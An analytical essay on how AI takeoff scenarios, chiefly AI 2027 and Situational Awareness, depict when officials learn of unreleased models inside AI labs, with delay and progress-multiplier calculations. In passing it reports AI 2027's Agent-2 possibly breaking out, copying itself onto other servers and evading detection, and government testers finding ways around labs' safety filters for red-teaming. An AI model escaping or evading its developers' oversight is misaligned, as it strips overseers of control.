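# How AI takeoff scenarios portray government awareness of progress inside AI labs

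## How to tell what officials know in a scenario

A takeoff scenario is a dated narrative of how artificial intelligence might advance from current systems to superhuman ones. It follows one or more frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, month by month to an ending. The best known is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published in April 2025. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, explained in AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that many people had made claims about what could happen with AI, but few had worked out what it would look like. The scenario was meant to give others a concrete story to disagree with.

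What governments do in these scenarios depends on what they know. Officials who have never heard of a model cannot test it, guard it or order a halt. Published scenarios differ widely on how much officials know. In some, the government learns of progress late. In *AI 2027*, a few dozen officials learn early while Congress does not. In others, somebody misleads the officials who are supposed to be in charge. The scenarios differ mostly over what officials know about models that the public has not seen.

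### Why labs use a model before they release it

Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, whether or not the company ever releases it. Some papers define it more narrowly. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) limits the term to systems that only the developing organisation can use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) counts any model that does privileged work in the lab, such as AI research or generating training data, even if customers can buy the same model. The wider sense is more useful for judging scenarios, because a lab can give a publicly available model permissions that no customer gets.

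Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the lab Anthropic, is a well-documented case. According to its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic first held a 24-hour review to check that the model would not damage internal systems, then opened an early version to staff on 24 February 2026. The card is dated 7 April, six weeks later. Anthropic decided against general release, largely because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, and offered it to a limited set of partners for defensive work. Government organisations were among the outside groups that tested it, so officials in at least one government had handled a model that the public could not use.

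Labs also have commercial reasons for secrecy. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers from frontier labs, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Twenty gave a clear view on whether labs would release models that can speed up AI research. Ten expected labs to keep these models in-house, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or on government action. The most common argument for secrecy, in 12 transcripts, was that release would help competitors. Ten interviewees pointed to scarce computing power, because a chip that serves customers cannot run experiments at the same time. Six mentioned security, including the risk that rivals would train cheap copies on the model's outputs.

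Ten transcripts contain the argument that labs' need for revenue and investors makes secrecy less likely. One startup founder thought people overrate the chance of secrecy because a lab has "to raise another $20 billion every year". But a lab can sell a weaker version of its model and keep the strong one secret. The counts are weak evidence of how likely secrecy is, because Field and colleagues invited 182 people and found many of the 25 who took part through papers and workshops on self-improving AI. The arguments are more useful as a list of the pressures on a lab.

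The interviewees generally used "internal" to mean withheld from the public or from customers, not necessarily from government agencies. But internal use does remove the chance that officials will find out by accident. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that a product on the market produces user reports, outside research and press coverage whatever its maker chooses to disclose, while a model in internal use produces none of these. Officials then have to learn about the model from the company or from someone who leaks the information.

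### Why the unreleased model could be the one that matters

A withheld model that does AI research affects people outside the company, while a withheld chatbot makes little difference to them, because the research model changes how soon its successors arrive. AI R&D automation is the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering that produce better AI systems, and it drives the progress in nearly every fast takeoff story.

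*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a feedback loop in which AI systems that can do research add to a lab's workforce, and the larger workforce produces better AI systems, which enlarge it again. This loop is fast in software because a lab can put an improved model to work almost at once, whereas a better chip needs a factory. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems reach expert level at today's running costs, a single frontier developer's computing power could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands the labs now employ.

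Whether the loop speeds up or dies down depends partly on how quickly good ideas become harder to find, which economists capture in *r*, the returns to research effort. If *r* is below 1 after full automation, progress fades; at exactly 1 it holds steady; above 1 it accelerates. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI, which would make progress ten times faster within about a year and a half if nothing else slowed it. Progress might be slower than that, because experiments need computing power, training data may run short, some tasks may be hard to automate, and a large training run can take three months however skilled the researchers are. The estimates of *r* also rest on limited data and simplified models.

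Chan and colleagues judge that productivity gains have not yet reached the level at which the loop would take off. But by Anthropic's own measurements, the share of its R&D work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. The paper has more than 20 authors, including senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic, who know the work first-hand and also have a stake in how important it looks.

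If a lab's AI systems are helping to build their successors, its public models are a poor guide to its progress. Staff use the newest system for research before the public has access to it, and Chan and colleagues note that substantial automation could take place without anyone outside seeing it. An official who follows only product launches would know only about the previous generation of systems.

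### Five questions to put to any scenario

1. *Which officials know?* A useful answer names an office: the president's national security staff, a congressional committee, an allied government, or a testing body such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department.

2. *What do they know?* That a model exists, what it can do and how the lab uses it are separate facts. Charnock and colleagues sort what outsiders would need into capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. For a takeoff, the telling items are how far the internal model outruns the public ones, what share of the lab's computing for running models goes to it, whether it works for seconds or for days without a human steering, and how many changes to the training process a human expert reviews. An official can have every benchmark score and none of this.

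3. *Through which channel?* A channel is the route by which an official learns something: a briefing, a legal report, a government test, a leak, espionage. The lab chooses what goes into a briefing. A statute can fix the topics of a report, but the lab still writes it. A test gives officials evidence of their own, limited to the version they receive and the time they have with it. A leak carries whatever the leaker had to hand.

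4. *How long after the capability existed?* The clock starts when the model can do the thing, which may be well before the lab announces it or even notices.

5. *Do they believe and understand it?* A warning that officials file away has reached them in a formal sense only.

A scenario may not answer all five questions directly, but the behaviour of its officials usually implies the missing answers. If a president acts within days of a breakthrough, the scenario assumes that the news reached the president quickly and that the president took it seriously. A reader can then ask whether either is likely.

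### What a delay costs

The fourth and fifth questions involve three delays. Detection delay is the time between a capability or incident arising and the lab noticing it. Reporting delay is the time from then until the lab's knowledge reaches a given official or body. Recognition delay is the time between officials being told and decision-makers accepting what the information means. Better testing inside the lab shortens detection delay, and a reporting duty may shorten reporting delay, but neither does much to shorten recognition delay.

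If AI is speeding up research, calendar time understates how much progress officials miss when their information is late. The progress multiplier corrects for this by measuring how many times faster algorithmic progress (getting more capability out of the same computing power) runs with AI help than without it. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, define the multiplier by comparing a leading lab that uses AI in its research with the same lab barred from using any AI newer than 2024. The comparison assumes that neither lab adds much computing power. If the first lab makes as much progress in one week as the second makes in five, the multiplier is 5.

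The progress that officials miss is the multiplier summed over the delay:

progress missed = ∫₀ᵈ *m*(*t*) d*t*

Here *d* is the delay in months and *m*(*t*) is the multiplier at time *t*. If the multiplier stays constant at *m*, this reduces to *d* × *m* months of ordinary algorithmic progress.

In an invented example, the multiplier is 3 throughout, and a lab's new model can run research projects of several weeks on its own from 1 January. The lab's engineers establish this on 1 February. The company briefs the White House on 1 April, but the president's advisers treat the briefing as salesmanship until a second demonstration on 1 July changes their minds. Congress first hears about the model when a newspaper breaks the story on 1 July, and congressional leaders accept it on 1 September.

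| Delay | White House | Progress missed | Congress | Progress missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1 month | 3 months | 1 month | 3 months |
| Reporting | 2 months | 6 months | 5 months | 15 months |
| Recognition | 3 months | 9 months | 2 months | 6 months |
| Total | 6 months | 18 months | 8 months | 24 months |

The White House was told early, but disbelief still accounted for half of its 18-month lag. That share would be larger if the multiplier were rising, because each later month of delay would cover more progress. For example, if the multiplier were 2 until April and 4 from then to July, the total would still be 18 months, but the recognition delay would account for 12 of them.

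The formula leaves out growth in computing power, so it understates how far a lab has moved if new data centres open in the meantime. It also counts progress that humans would have made unaided. Subtracting *d* leaves the part due to AI, which is 12 of the 18 months in the White House's case. Finally, the formula measures how out of date officials are, not the harm this causes. Six months of ignorance makes no difference to policy if officials would not have acted on the knowledge.

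The hardest part is finding *m*. Kokotajlo and Lifland warn that their forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment. It is also easy to use the wrong number. They suppose, for instance, that superhuman coding AI would make coding about 100 times faster but research as a whole only about five times faster, because experiments would still take time to run and someone would still have to decide what to try next. Mythos Preview is a real example of this gap. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic's staff estimated that the model made them four times as productive on average. Anthropic nevertheless concluded that the model did not compress two years of progress into one, which would mean a multiplier of roughly 2, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. A reader who put 4 into the formula would probably have made the effect of every delay look more than twice as large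 as it was.

### Common misreadings

The statement "the government knows" deserves the most distrust, because officials learn things at different times, and those with the best information may have no power to act on it. Charnock and colleagues describe how Anthropic and OpenAI gave CAISI and its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), access to non-public versions of the filters that block dangerous requests. The institutes' testers found ways around the filters, and the companies used the findings to strengthen them. Those testers knew something about the labs' safeguards that hardly anyone else in either government did. That doesn't mean a senator knew it, or that the testers knew how much of the labs' research AI was doing. In the invented case above, a scenario could truthfully say that the government learned in April or that it learned in July, depending on which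 officials it meant.

Readers also tend to mistake a contract or a briefing for evidence that officials understand a lab's systems. A ministry that buys a lab's model gets the version built for customers. Kwon and Casper describe a different version that the lab's own staff may be running, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests and can write to experimental code and launch training runs. Officials learn little about this internal version from using the customer one. In briefings and written reports, officials can't check a summary that arrives without the underlying data, and the summary goes out of date. A lab can retrain an internal model and connect it to other systems between reports, with no release date to mark the change. With a progress multiplier of 3, an accurate report that is three months old is nine months of ordinary progress behind.

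Briefings have some value, because an official who has had one knows whom to call and what to ask for, which shortens the next delay. But a scenario that moves straight from "the lab briefed the president" to "the president grasped the stakes" sets the recognition delay at zero, which needs justification.

A third mistake is to treat everything in a scenario as its authors' forecast. Lifland said in the AXRP interview that he and his co-authors tried to write what they thought most likely on the big questions in *AI 2027*, including government involvement, and then filled in details they knew were individually improbable. He gave the particular goals of the story's AI a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. The disgruntled employee's memo that reaches the *New York Times* in the story looks like another such detail, because a leak of some kind is plausible but this particular one is unlikely.

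A scenario that aims to be realistic can also include strange events. Lifland gave the example of a month-by-month story in which some wild event has a 3% chance of happening each month. An author who always picks the most likely outcome for each month will never include the event, even though it has about a 52% chance of happening at least once in two years. He thought *AI 2027* had, if anything, too few surprises. So a leak or a theft in a scenario may represent a class of events from which officials would learn something, and it can be likely that at least one event of that class happens even if the specific one described is unlikely.

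*AI 2027* has two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which the leading company slows down. The authors thought the race more likely and wrote the slowdown partly to see what success would require, so what officials achieve in it is conditional on things going well. But they did seriously expect the leading lab to bring the government in, and the whole story should not be dismissed as fiction. Lifland reasoned that a company that hid very capable systems and was later found out would damage its relationship with the government, which it needs, especially for help in protecting its models from theft. A reader can dispute this claim about motives without settling any of the dates in the plot.

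## Officials learn late in Situational Awareness

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on the OpenAI team studying how to control AI systems smarter than people, published a 165-page essay series, *Situational Awareness*. He forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do everything an AI researcher does at a computer, for around 2027, and superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by 2030. He presented this as the single most likely path, with very large error bars. Axios (2024), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, noted that he now ran an AGI-focused investment firm and that the series relied on a good deal of speculation.

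*Situational Awareness* discusses the government mostly in the chapter *The Project*. It predicts that the United States will have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. Before then, it expects nearly everyone in Washington to miss what is coming, whereas a few officials in *AI 2027* learn early.

### From public shocks to a government project

Aschenbrenner expected the next "truly shocking" jumps in capability around 2025 or 2026. AI would beat people with doctorates at raw problem-solving and earn big technology companies more than $100 billion a year, and some companies would be worth $10 trillion. Anyone who had still not taken notice would see AI agents begin to automate software engineering and other office work widely by 2027 or 2028.

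Around 2026 or 2027, the mood in Washington turns sombre, and people in the Pentagon and Congress start asking whether the country needs a Manhattan Project for AGI. The project starts between late 2026 and 2028. A few hundred researchers move to a secure site, the leading labs merge more or less voluntarily, Congress appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and power, and democratic allies form a coalition. Aschenbrenner does not insist on literal nationalisation. He thinks the labs might work with the Defense Department as Boeing does, or form a joint venture with cloud companies and the government.

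Officials in *Situational Awareness* learn what is coming later than insiders do. In the last chapter, *Parting Thoughts*, Aschenbrenner guesses that a few hundred people in the world understood in 2024 what was about to happen. But officials do not miss the whole takeoff. In his main timeline, the government project is running by 2027/28, and the intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, is under way by 2028/29. He treats government involvement as certain but its timing as open. Officials might catch on a couple of years before the explosion or in the middle of it. If they catch on in the middle, he expects chaos, with the labs' secrets already stolen.

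### What reaches officials, and what doesn't

Aschenbrenner rarely says which officials know. He mentions the Pentagon, congressional briefings and "key officials" who will need time to prepare, but no president or agency receives a dated warning. Congress and even the vice president did not know about the original Manhattan Project, and he suggests having the Senate confirm the new project's leaders to avoid repeating this.

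Officials learn in general terms that AGI is close and will matter in war, mostly from evidence anyone can see, such as what AI products can do and how much money they make. As the evidence builds up, scientists and executives converge on this view and officials follow them. Aschenbrenner adds two kinds of shock that might speed this up. One is a frightening demonstration, such as an AI that helps novices make bioweapons or hacks critical systems by itself. The other is the discovery that Chinese agents have infiltrated the leading labs, which he thinks is fairly likely to be a major part of the final trigger. He describes the effect of these shocks as a public stir, though either could start out secret.

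The series' two most relevant chapters describe no route by which a lab reports an unreleased model to the government. *Lock Down the Labs*, the chapter on security, describes how staff leak information by gossiping at parties and storing secrets on easily hacked software, and how they could take what they know to a Chinese employer. Aschenbrenner quotes the investor Marc Andreessen's assumption that China gets nightly downloads of all American AI research. If Andreessen is right, Chinese intelligence knows more about a lab's unreleased work than most of the US government does. Aschenbrenner also writes that the national security adviser "would have a mental breakdown if he understood" how weak lab security is, which implies that the adviser doesn't know. Aschenbrenner's remedies, including security clearances and National Security Agency attacks on the labs' defences to find weaknesses,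 would bring officials inside the labs. But these measures come after the government has become aware of the labs' progress, so they don't explain how it finds out.

The other chapter, *From AGI to Superintelligence*, describes a more serious gap. Aschenbrenner estimates how many AI researchers a lab could run around 2027. Tens of millions of chips would generate roughly a trillion tokens (pieces of words) an hour. He supposes that a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour, so the chips could do the thinking of about 200 million people. If the lab reserves half the chips for experiments, the rest could do the thinking of 100 million. These AI researchers would not appear on a payroll, and an official could see the data centres and their electricity demand without knowing whether the chips were being used to serve customers or to design the next model.

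Even a lab's finished internal models would become a worse guide to progress. Aschenbrenner thinks a lab might do only one or two big training runs during a year-long intelligence explosion, each combining many improvements found in smaller experiments. Officials who judged progress by finished models would see no change for months and then an enormous jump. In a footnote to the same chapter, he points out that AI research may be easier to automate than biology, so the explosion could come before any biological warning shot. This weakens one of his two examples of a frightening demonstration, but not the other, which is hacking.

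Aschenbrenner writes that the federal government would of course step in if a lab developed superintelligence tomorrow, but this assumes that somebody tells the government. In the terms of the previous section, he spends many pages on recognition delay and assumes without argument that the reporting delay is close to zero.

The assumption has some merit. Some of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed argued that labs' need for investors works against secrecy, and people talk. Aschenbrenner says he based the series on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and "SF-gossip". The series is thus an example of the informal channel he relies on, with a former employee telling the public where he thinks things are heading without releasing internal documents. The blog post *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026) relates his account of a more formal attempt, a memo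 about poor security that he sent to OpenAI's board. He says the company dismissed him in spring 2024 after he shared it. Gossip and essays can persuade officials that something is coming, but officials are unlikely to learn from them what a particular model can do or when it gained that ability.

### Covid

Aschenbrenner uses the US response to Covid in spring 2020 as his model for how the government could suddenly wake up to AI. In late February he could see that the virus was spreading exponentially and expected hospitals to collapse, while the mayor of New York was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows. Within a few weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than 10% of GDP. He calls the response late and crude, but dramatic.

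The general warning of a pandemic was years old. Just Security's *Timeline of the Coronavirus Pandemic and U.S. Response* records that Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that a new, easily transmitted microbe could spread rapidly and kill millions. Specific evidence was public by 23 January 2020, when China locked down Wuhan. The United States declared a national emergency seven weeks later, on 13 March.

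Those seven weeks were almost entirely recognition delay. Anyone could follow the case counts, and Aschenbrenner used public information to buy masks and bet against the stock market. Then hospitals filled up and nobody could ignore the pandemic. An unreleased model that does AI research has no such effect on the public. A closer parallel, which Aschenbrenner doesn't discuss, is Wuhan in the first days of January 2020, when local authorities held the best evidence and the police reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, for warning his colleagues.

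Covid supports his claim that a government can reverse itself within weeks, but a delay of that length may be harmful in a takeoff. In the slower version of his intelligence explosion, AI progresses at least three times faster in 2027/28 and at least ten times faster in 2028/29. During seven weeks of disbelief, AI would make at least 21 weeks of ordinary progress in the earlier period and at least 70 weeks in the later one.

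Protecting AI models would also take longer than the first measures against Covid. A government can close schools in days, but Aschenbrenner thinks that protecting a model from a determined foreign state requires years of preparation, including new hardware and differently designed data centres. A government that recognised the danger as late as it did in March 2020 could fund this protection immediately and still not have it in time.

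### The atomic bomb, 1939 to 1941

The second analogy involves a much longer delay. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard drafted a letter, signed by Albert Einstein, telling President Roosevelt that an atomic bomb might be possible. Aschenbrenner writes in *The Project* that the government set up an Advisory Committee on Uranium, which achieved little. Enrico Fermi, whose experiments were central to the work, waited months for $6,000, about $135,000 in today's money. Szilard believed that official sluggishness delayed the project by at least a year. Aschenbrenner says that the British government concluded in March 1941 that a bomb was inevitable, and that the American committee ignored the British report for months. The full-scale effort began that December, more than two years after Einstein's letter.

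This strongly supports the idea that officials can have a warning and do nothing. But the scientists told the government with very little delay. Szilard and his colleagues went to the president years before anyone could build a bomb, because they wanted the state to act and had no other way to pay for the work. They had no investors to reassure or product to protect. The executives of an AI company might want the government's help against spies, but they also have the commercial reasons for secrecy that Field and colleagues heard from AI researchers.

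Another of Aschenbrenner's stories from the same years fits the AI case better. In the autumn of 1940 Fermi found that graphite could work as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons so that a chain reaction can continue, and Szilard persuaded him not to publish. A few months later the German physicist Walther Bothe measured graphite incorrectly and concluded that it would not work. The German project had no published figure to check his result against and chose heavy water, which Aschenbrenner says ultimately doomed it. *Lock Down the Labs* uses the story to argue for keeping secrets from enemies, but secrecy can also mislead anyone else who depends on the open literature. American officials who knew AI only through its public products would likewise lack the unpublished results they needed to correct their mistakes.

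In both analogies, the government eventually mobilised. A fair test would include warnings that never led to a response on that scale, such as those about climate change. Officials have had the evidence for decades, and Aschenbrenner himself dismisses the idea of a safety treaty with China in *The Free World Must Prevail* by asking how the climate treaties have gone. His analogies therefore show that officials can recognise a danger late and still respond decisively, but not that they usually do. They also provide little insight into what happens when a private company controls the evidence.

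### Is the project inevitable?

Aschenbrenner calls his main claim descriptive. He argues that superintelligence would decide wars, so no government would leave a chief executive in command of it, just as none would let a chief executive keep nuclear weapons. His friends in San Francisco were surprised when he told them this, but most came to find it obvious.

Aschenbrenner's argument depends on AGI turning out as he expects. *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) objects that his case for imminent AGI rests on assumptions that need more scrutiny. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* describes the argument as a series circuit, in which one failed part breaks the whole circuit. If computing power does not produce AGI on schedule, there is no near-term military advantage and no reason for a crash project.

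Even if AGI arrives on time, officials could respond in other ways, such as regulation or inspections. Aschenbrenner rejects regulation because he thinks it would be too slow when the situation changes every week. That is a reason to prefer a government project, but it isn't evidence that officials will choose one, and governments do choose slow tools in emergencies. As The New Atlantis observed in *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he "both calls for and expects" a new Manhattan Project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) more cautiously analyses direct government control as a possible scenario.

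The forecast is also hard to falsify, because "some form" of government project could mean almost anything from a defence contract to a takeover of the labs. Its more specific predictions are easier to check, namely that the labs will merge, the core researchers will move to a secure site, and Congress will provide trillions of dollars.

### Does the essay help to create what it predicts?

International relations scholars use "securitisation" for the process by which an issue becomes a security matter. Someone with standing presents it as a threat to survival, an audience accepts this, and measures that would normally be unacceptable become acceptable. On this view, Aschenbrenner made a security race with China more likely by telling American officials that they were already in one and had to win it. *Retrospective Book Review*, a newsletter's assessment of *Situational Awareness* a little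 over a year after its publication, objects on similar grounds. It argues that the harder the two countries race, the less likely anyone is to keep control of the AI, in which case it hardly matters who wins.

There is some evidence that *Situational Awareness* has been influential. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) credits Aschenbrenner with bringing the idea of a Manhattan Project for superintelligence into the mainstream, and notes that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has formally recommended one for AGI. But it also says that people in Silicon Valley had discussed the idea for years, so the commission might have reached its recommendation without him. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* adds that his policy proposals favour many of the investments he has described, which matters even if he is sincere.

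Aschenbrenner's best defence is that if an AI system can disable an enemy's military networks, governments will want it whether or not anyone has written an essay. He expects the same public leaps in capability, valuations and growing consensus to alert Beijing as well as Washington. Even if his forecast came true because officials read it, it would still be correct.

This defence supports his prediction that the state will get involved better than it supports his account of how officials learn. Officials persuaded by an essay know an argument about where AI is going, but they may know nothing about the models inside any particular lab. They could set up a large project because of that argument and still be months out of date on the labs' progress.

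### How the forecasts have done

*Retrospective Book Review* found it at least plausible that the capability forecasts for 2025/26 were on track, citing AI's results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its author felt intuitively that AI would not replace remote workers by 2027 or 2028, but he admitted that his intuitions about AI had been wrong many times.

*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* grades the series on evidence up to 21 May 2026. Most of the technology and infrastructure forecasts it examines had come true or had good support. Aschenbrenner expected models to master GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, within one or two model generations. The best model when he wrote scored 60%, and by May 2026 one had reached 94.3%. The political forecasts had mostly failed so far. The labs had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions, and no coalition of democracies existed.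 Aschenbrenner expected the US government to treat AI increasingly as a matter of national security, but it had loosened its controls on AI chip exports.

The blog post unfairly faults Aschenbrenner for predicting full nationalisation, which he said was not necessary. It counts the growth of defence contracting, including a $200 million contract between Anthropic and the Defense Department, as a partial success for his political forecasts. It says the computing and energy forecasts held up better because those areas follow steady trends, while political decisions depend on elections and coalitions.

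Aschenbrenner expected visible leaps in AI to make officials recognise its importance, and that recognition to produce a government project. The leaps came more or less on time but the project didn't, which suggests that this mechanism is weaker than he thought. Perhaps officials still hadn't grasped what the leaps meant, but they may have understood and wanted something else. In November 2025, an executive order, the Genesis Mission, used explicit Manhattan Project language to put national laboratories to work on AI for science. In the same month, the administration authorised the sale of 70,000 advanced chips to companies in the Gulf. Officials who took these steps had plainly heard that AI is important, so the absence of a government project by May 2026 is poor evidence that they were ignorant.

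The spy scandal that Aschenbrenner thought would bring every senator into the debate also looks less likely now, because China has progressed through legal copying. According to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Chinese labs kept close to the frontier by studying published papers and reverse engineering, and did not need to steal models.

None of the political deadlines in Situational Awareness had passed by early October 2026. Situational Awareness places the shift to a sombre mood in Washington in 2026 or 2027, and the start of the government project between late 2026 and the end of 2028. The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 and the Super Intelligence Force, whose head President Trump named in October, suggest that AI had moved up the agenda, but the leading labs were still separate, competing companies. They would have had to start merging within about three months to meet the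 earliest start date for the project.

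## A few officials learn early in AI 2027

Aschenbrenner expected publicly visible evidence to persuade the US government. In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the leading lab itself tells officials about its progress. The lab, a fictional American company called OpenBrain, is three to nine months ahead of its rivals and keeps its best models for its own research. A small part of the executive branch learns about these models within weeks or months. Congress and most allies learn much later, and Chinese spies learn before almost everyone else.

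Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who led the project, told Lawfare in a 2026 interview that the story was his team's best guess, at each point, of what would most likely happen next. According to a note added to *AI 2027* in November 2025, 2027 was the team's single most likely year for AGI when they published, but their median estimates were somewhat later. They also thought progress during 2027 could be up to about five times slower or faster than in the story. The order in which people find out is therefore more informative than the specific months.

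### Fifty officials in January

In January 2027, OpenBrain has Agent-2, a model that triples the speed of its algorithmic progress. The safety team finds that Agent-2 might be able to break out of the company, copy itself onto other servers and avoid detection if it tried. OpenBrain cites such dangers as its reason for not releasing the model, though it also wants to concentrate on research.

AI 2027 limits knowledge of Agent-2's full capabilities to a "silo" and breaks down its membership in a footnote. Two hundred members work for OpenBrain. Of these, 140 improve the models' capabilities, 25 handle security, monitoring and control, 15 prepare for dangerous capabilities, and 10 are executives. The other 10 work on alignment, or getting an AI to pursue the goals its developers intend. The silo also includes 50 government officials: 15 from the White House, 10 each from the Defense Department,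 the Energy Department and CISA (the federal cybersecurity agency), and 5 from the US AI Safety Institute (now called CAISI).

Nobody in the silo comes from Congress, the courts or an allied government. Only the five people from the Institute belong to an organisation that mainly tests AI models, so most officials who know about Agent-2 probably depend on OpenBrain to explain the model's test results. The silo also contains several Chinese spies, often people Beijing has coerced by threatening their families.

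It is unclear how the 50 officials know about Agent-2 in January, since OpenBrain doesn't present it to the National Security Council, the Defense Department and the Institute until February. Some may have learned through the contract the Defense Department signed with OpenBrain in late 2026, or the footnote may include people who were added to the silo later. Either way, the reporting delay is about a month at most.

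The officials who see the presentation care most about hacking. Agent-2 is only slightly worse than the best human hackers, and OpenBrain can run thousands of copies at once. AI rises from fifth to second among the administration's priorities. A staffer writes the president a memo with options ranging from no change to full nationalisation. On the advice of people from the technology industry, the president only adds security requirements to OpenBrain's contract.

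The briefing goes wrong in a believable way. The officials hear about a model that speeds up AI research, but they focus on the part that resembles a weapon they already understand. AI 2027 explains that when AI made research only two or three times faster, it was easy to think of the AI as a good personal assistant. The White House therefore learns about the model early, when its most important feature, the research speedup, looks least alarming.

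### Who learns what, and how late

Each delay in the table starts from the month the model first runs inside OpenBrain. The story dates events by month, so each figure could be off by several weeks.

| Actor | What they learn, and when in 2027 | Channel | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| President and White House | Agent-2 by February; an early Agent-3 by May; the intelligence explosion in August | Staff in the silo; company briefings | Up to 1 month for Agent-2; up to 2 for Agent-3; 5 from Agent-3 to grasping the explosion |
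| Defense, Energy, CISA, AI Safety Institute | Agent-2 in January or February | 35 staff in the silo; a presentation to Defense and the Institute | Up to 1 month |
| Congress | Agent-3-mini in July; Agent-4 in October | Product release; leak to the press | 4 months after Agent-3; about 1 after Agent-4 |
| UK | Agent-3 in August; Agent-4 in October | Limited access from Washington; leak | 5 months; about 1 |
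| Other Five Eyes allies | Agent-3 in August; Agent-4 in October | Limited access from Washington; leak | 5 months; about 1 |
| EU | Agent-4 in October | Leak | About 1 month |
| China | Agent-2 by January; the design of Agent-3 and plans for Agent-4 by August | Spies; theft of Agent-2 in February | Little or none for Agent-2; Agent-4 not yet running |
| Public | Agent-3-mini in July; Agent-4 in October | Product release; leak | 4 months after Agent-3; about 1 after Agent-4 |

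Agent-3, which appears in March, codes better than any human. In July, OpenBrain announces that it has achieved AGI and starts selling Agent-3-mini, a cheaper, weaker version of Agent-3. Agent-4, which arrives in September, does AI research better than any human.

The delay before Congress learns of Agent-4 is only one month because a whistleblower intervenes. OpenBrain never releases Agent-2, and the story never shows Congress as a body learning of it. Some members may hear rumours, since news of the models is spreading slowly through the government by May. But AI 2027 describes Congress as too slow, too divided or deferential to the president, and too poorly informed to stop the company.

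The Chinese government is much better informed. Its spies have been inside OpenBrain for years, and its hackers steal Agent-2 in February. The US uses wiretaps to catch the last spy in August, but by then China knows how Agent-3 works and what OpenBrain plans for Agent-4. China's leaders know of Agent-4 about two months before the US Congress does.

Real legislators have had more general warning than their fictional counterparts. Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, according to the AI Futures Project. An outside forecaster can tell senators what to worry about, but not which model a lab's researchers started using last month.

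### Why London is left out

Before 2027, OpenBrain promised to share its models with UK AISI before deploying them, but it defines deployment as release outside the company. It uses Agent-2 and Agent-3 internally, so it can withhold them without breaking its promise, and in May the British government knows nothing about them. The EU is in much the same position because OpenBrain has not deployed its best models there.

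This is one of the most useful details in the scenario, because readers can check any real agreement for the same gap. A promise to test models "before deployment" made sense when labs built models to sell them, but it gives no warning of a model used mainly to build the next one.

In August, the White House expects a confrontation with China and gives its partners in the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance with the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, useful information and limited access to some copies of Agent-3. Agent-4 is running by September. When the allies learn about it from the press in October, they realise that the US had been showing them obsolete models. An ally can therefore have access to frontier AI and still be badly out of date, if the government providing that access chooses what to share.

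Britain was better informed in one real case. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the British and American governments received briefings, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability and raises governance questions* (2026). Because the briefings came with the announcement, they don't show when the British government first learned of the model, which Anthropic's staff had been using for six weeks. Britain also isn't guaranteed equal treatment, since the White House asked in 2026 for US testers to see models before UK AISI does.

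### What the delays cost

*AI 2027* gives progress multipliers for most stages of the story, so readers can apply the formula from the first section to its delays. Agent-3 multiplies the speed of algorithmic progress by four. If the president first sees it two months after it appears, OpenBrain has already made 2 × 4 = 8 months of ordinary progress. Agent-4 multiplies the speed by 50. If officials hear about a problem with it one month late, they have missed 50 months, or about four years, of ordinary progress.

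Adding up the progress between Agent-2's arrival and the October leak requires an assumption about the months for which AI 2027 gives no multiplier. The simplest is that each multiplier holds until the next one given.

| Period in 2027 | Multiplier | Months of ordinary algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|
| January–February | 3 | 6 |
| March–May | 4 | 12 |
| June–July | 10 | 20 |
| August | 25 | 25 |
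| September | 50 | 50 |
| Total | | 113 |

A senator who learned nothing between 1 January and 1 October would be almost nine and a half years behind. Even if the release of Agent-3-mini on 1 July brought the senator completely up to date, which is a generous assumption for a weaker version of a model from March, OpenBrain would make another 85 months of progress by October. A product release therefore closes the gap only briefly, and the gap then grows faster than it did before.

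The White House's delay over Agent-3 comes mostly from being slow to understand its significance. OpenBrain makes eight months of progress in March and April, before the news reaches the president. The president and his advisers then agree that AGI is probably imminent but disagree about what follows, and they don't grasp that an intelligence explosion is under way until August. From May to the end of July, the company makes 24 months of progress (4 in May and 10 each in June and July), three times as much as during the reporting delay. Persuading the president in May would therefore have helped more than a faster briefing in March.

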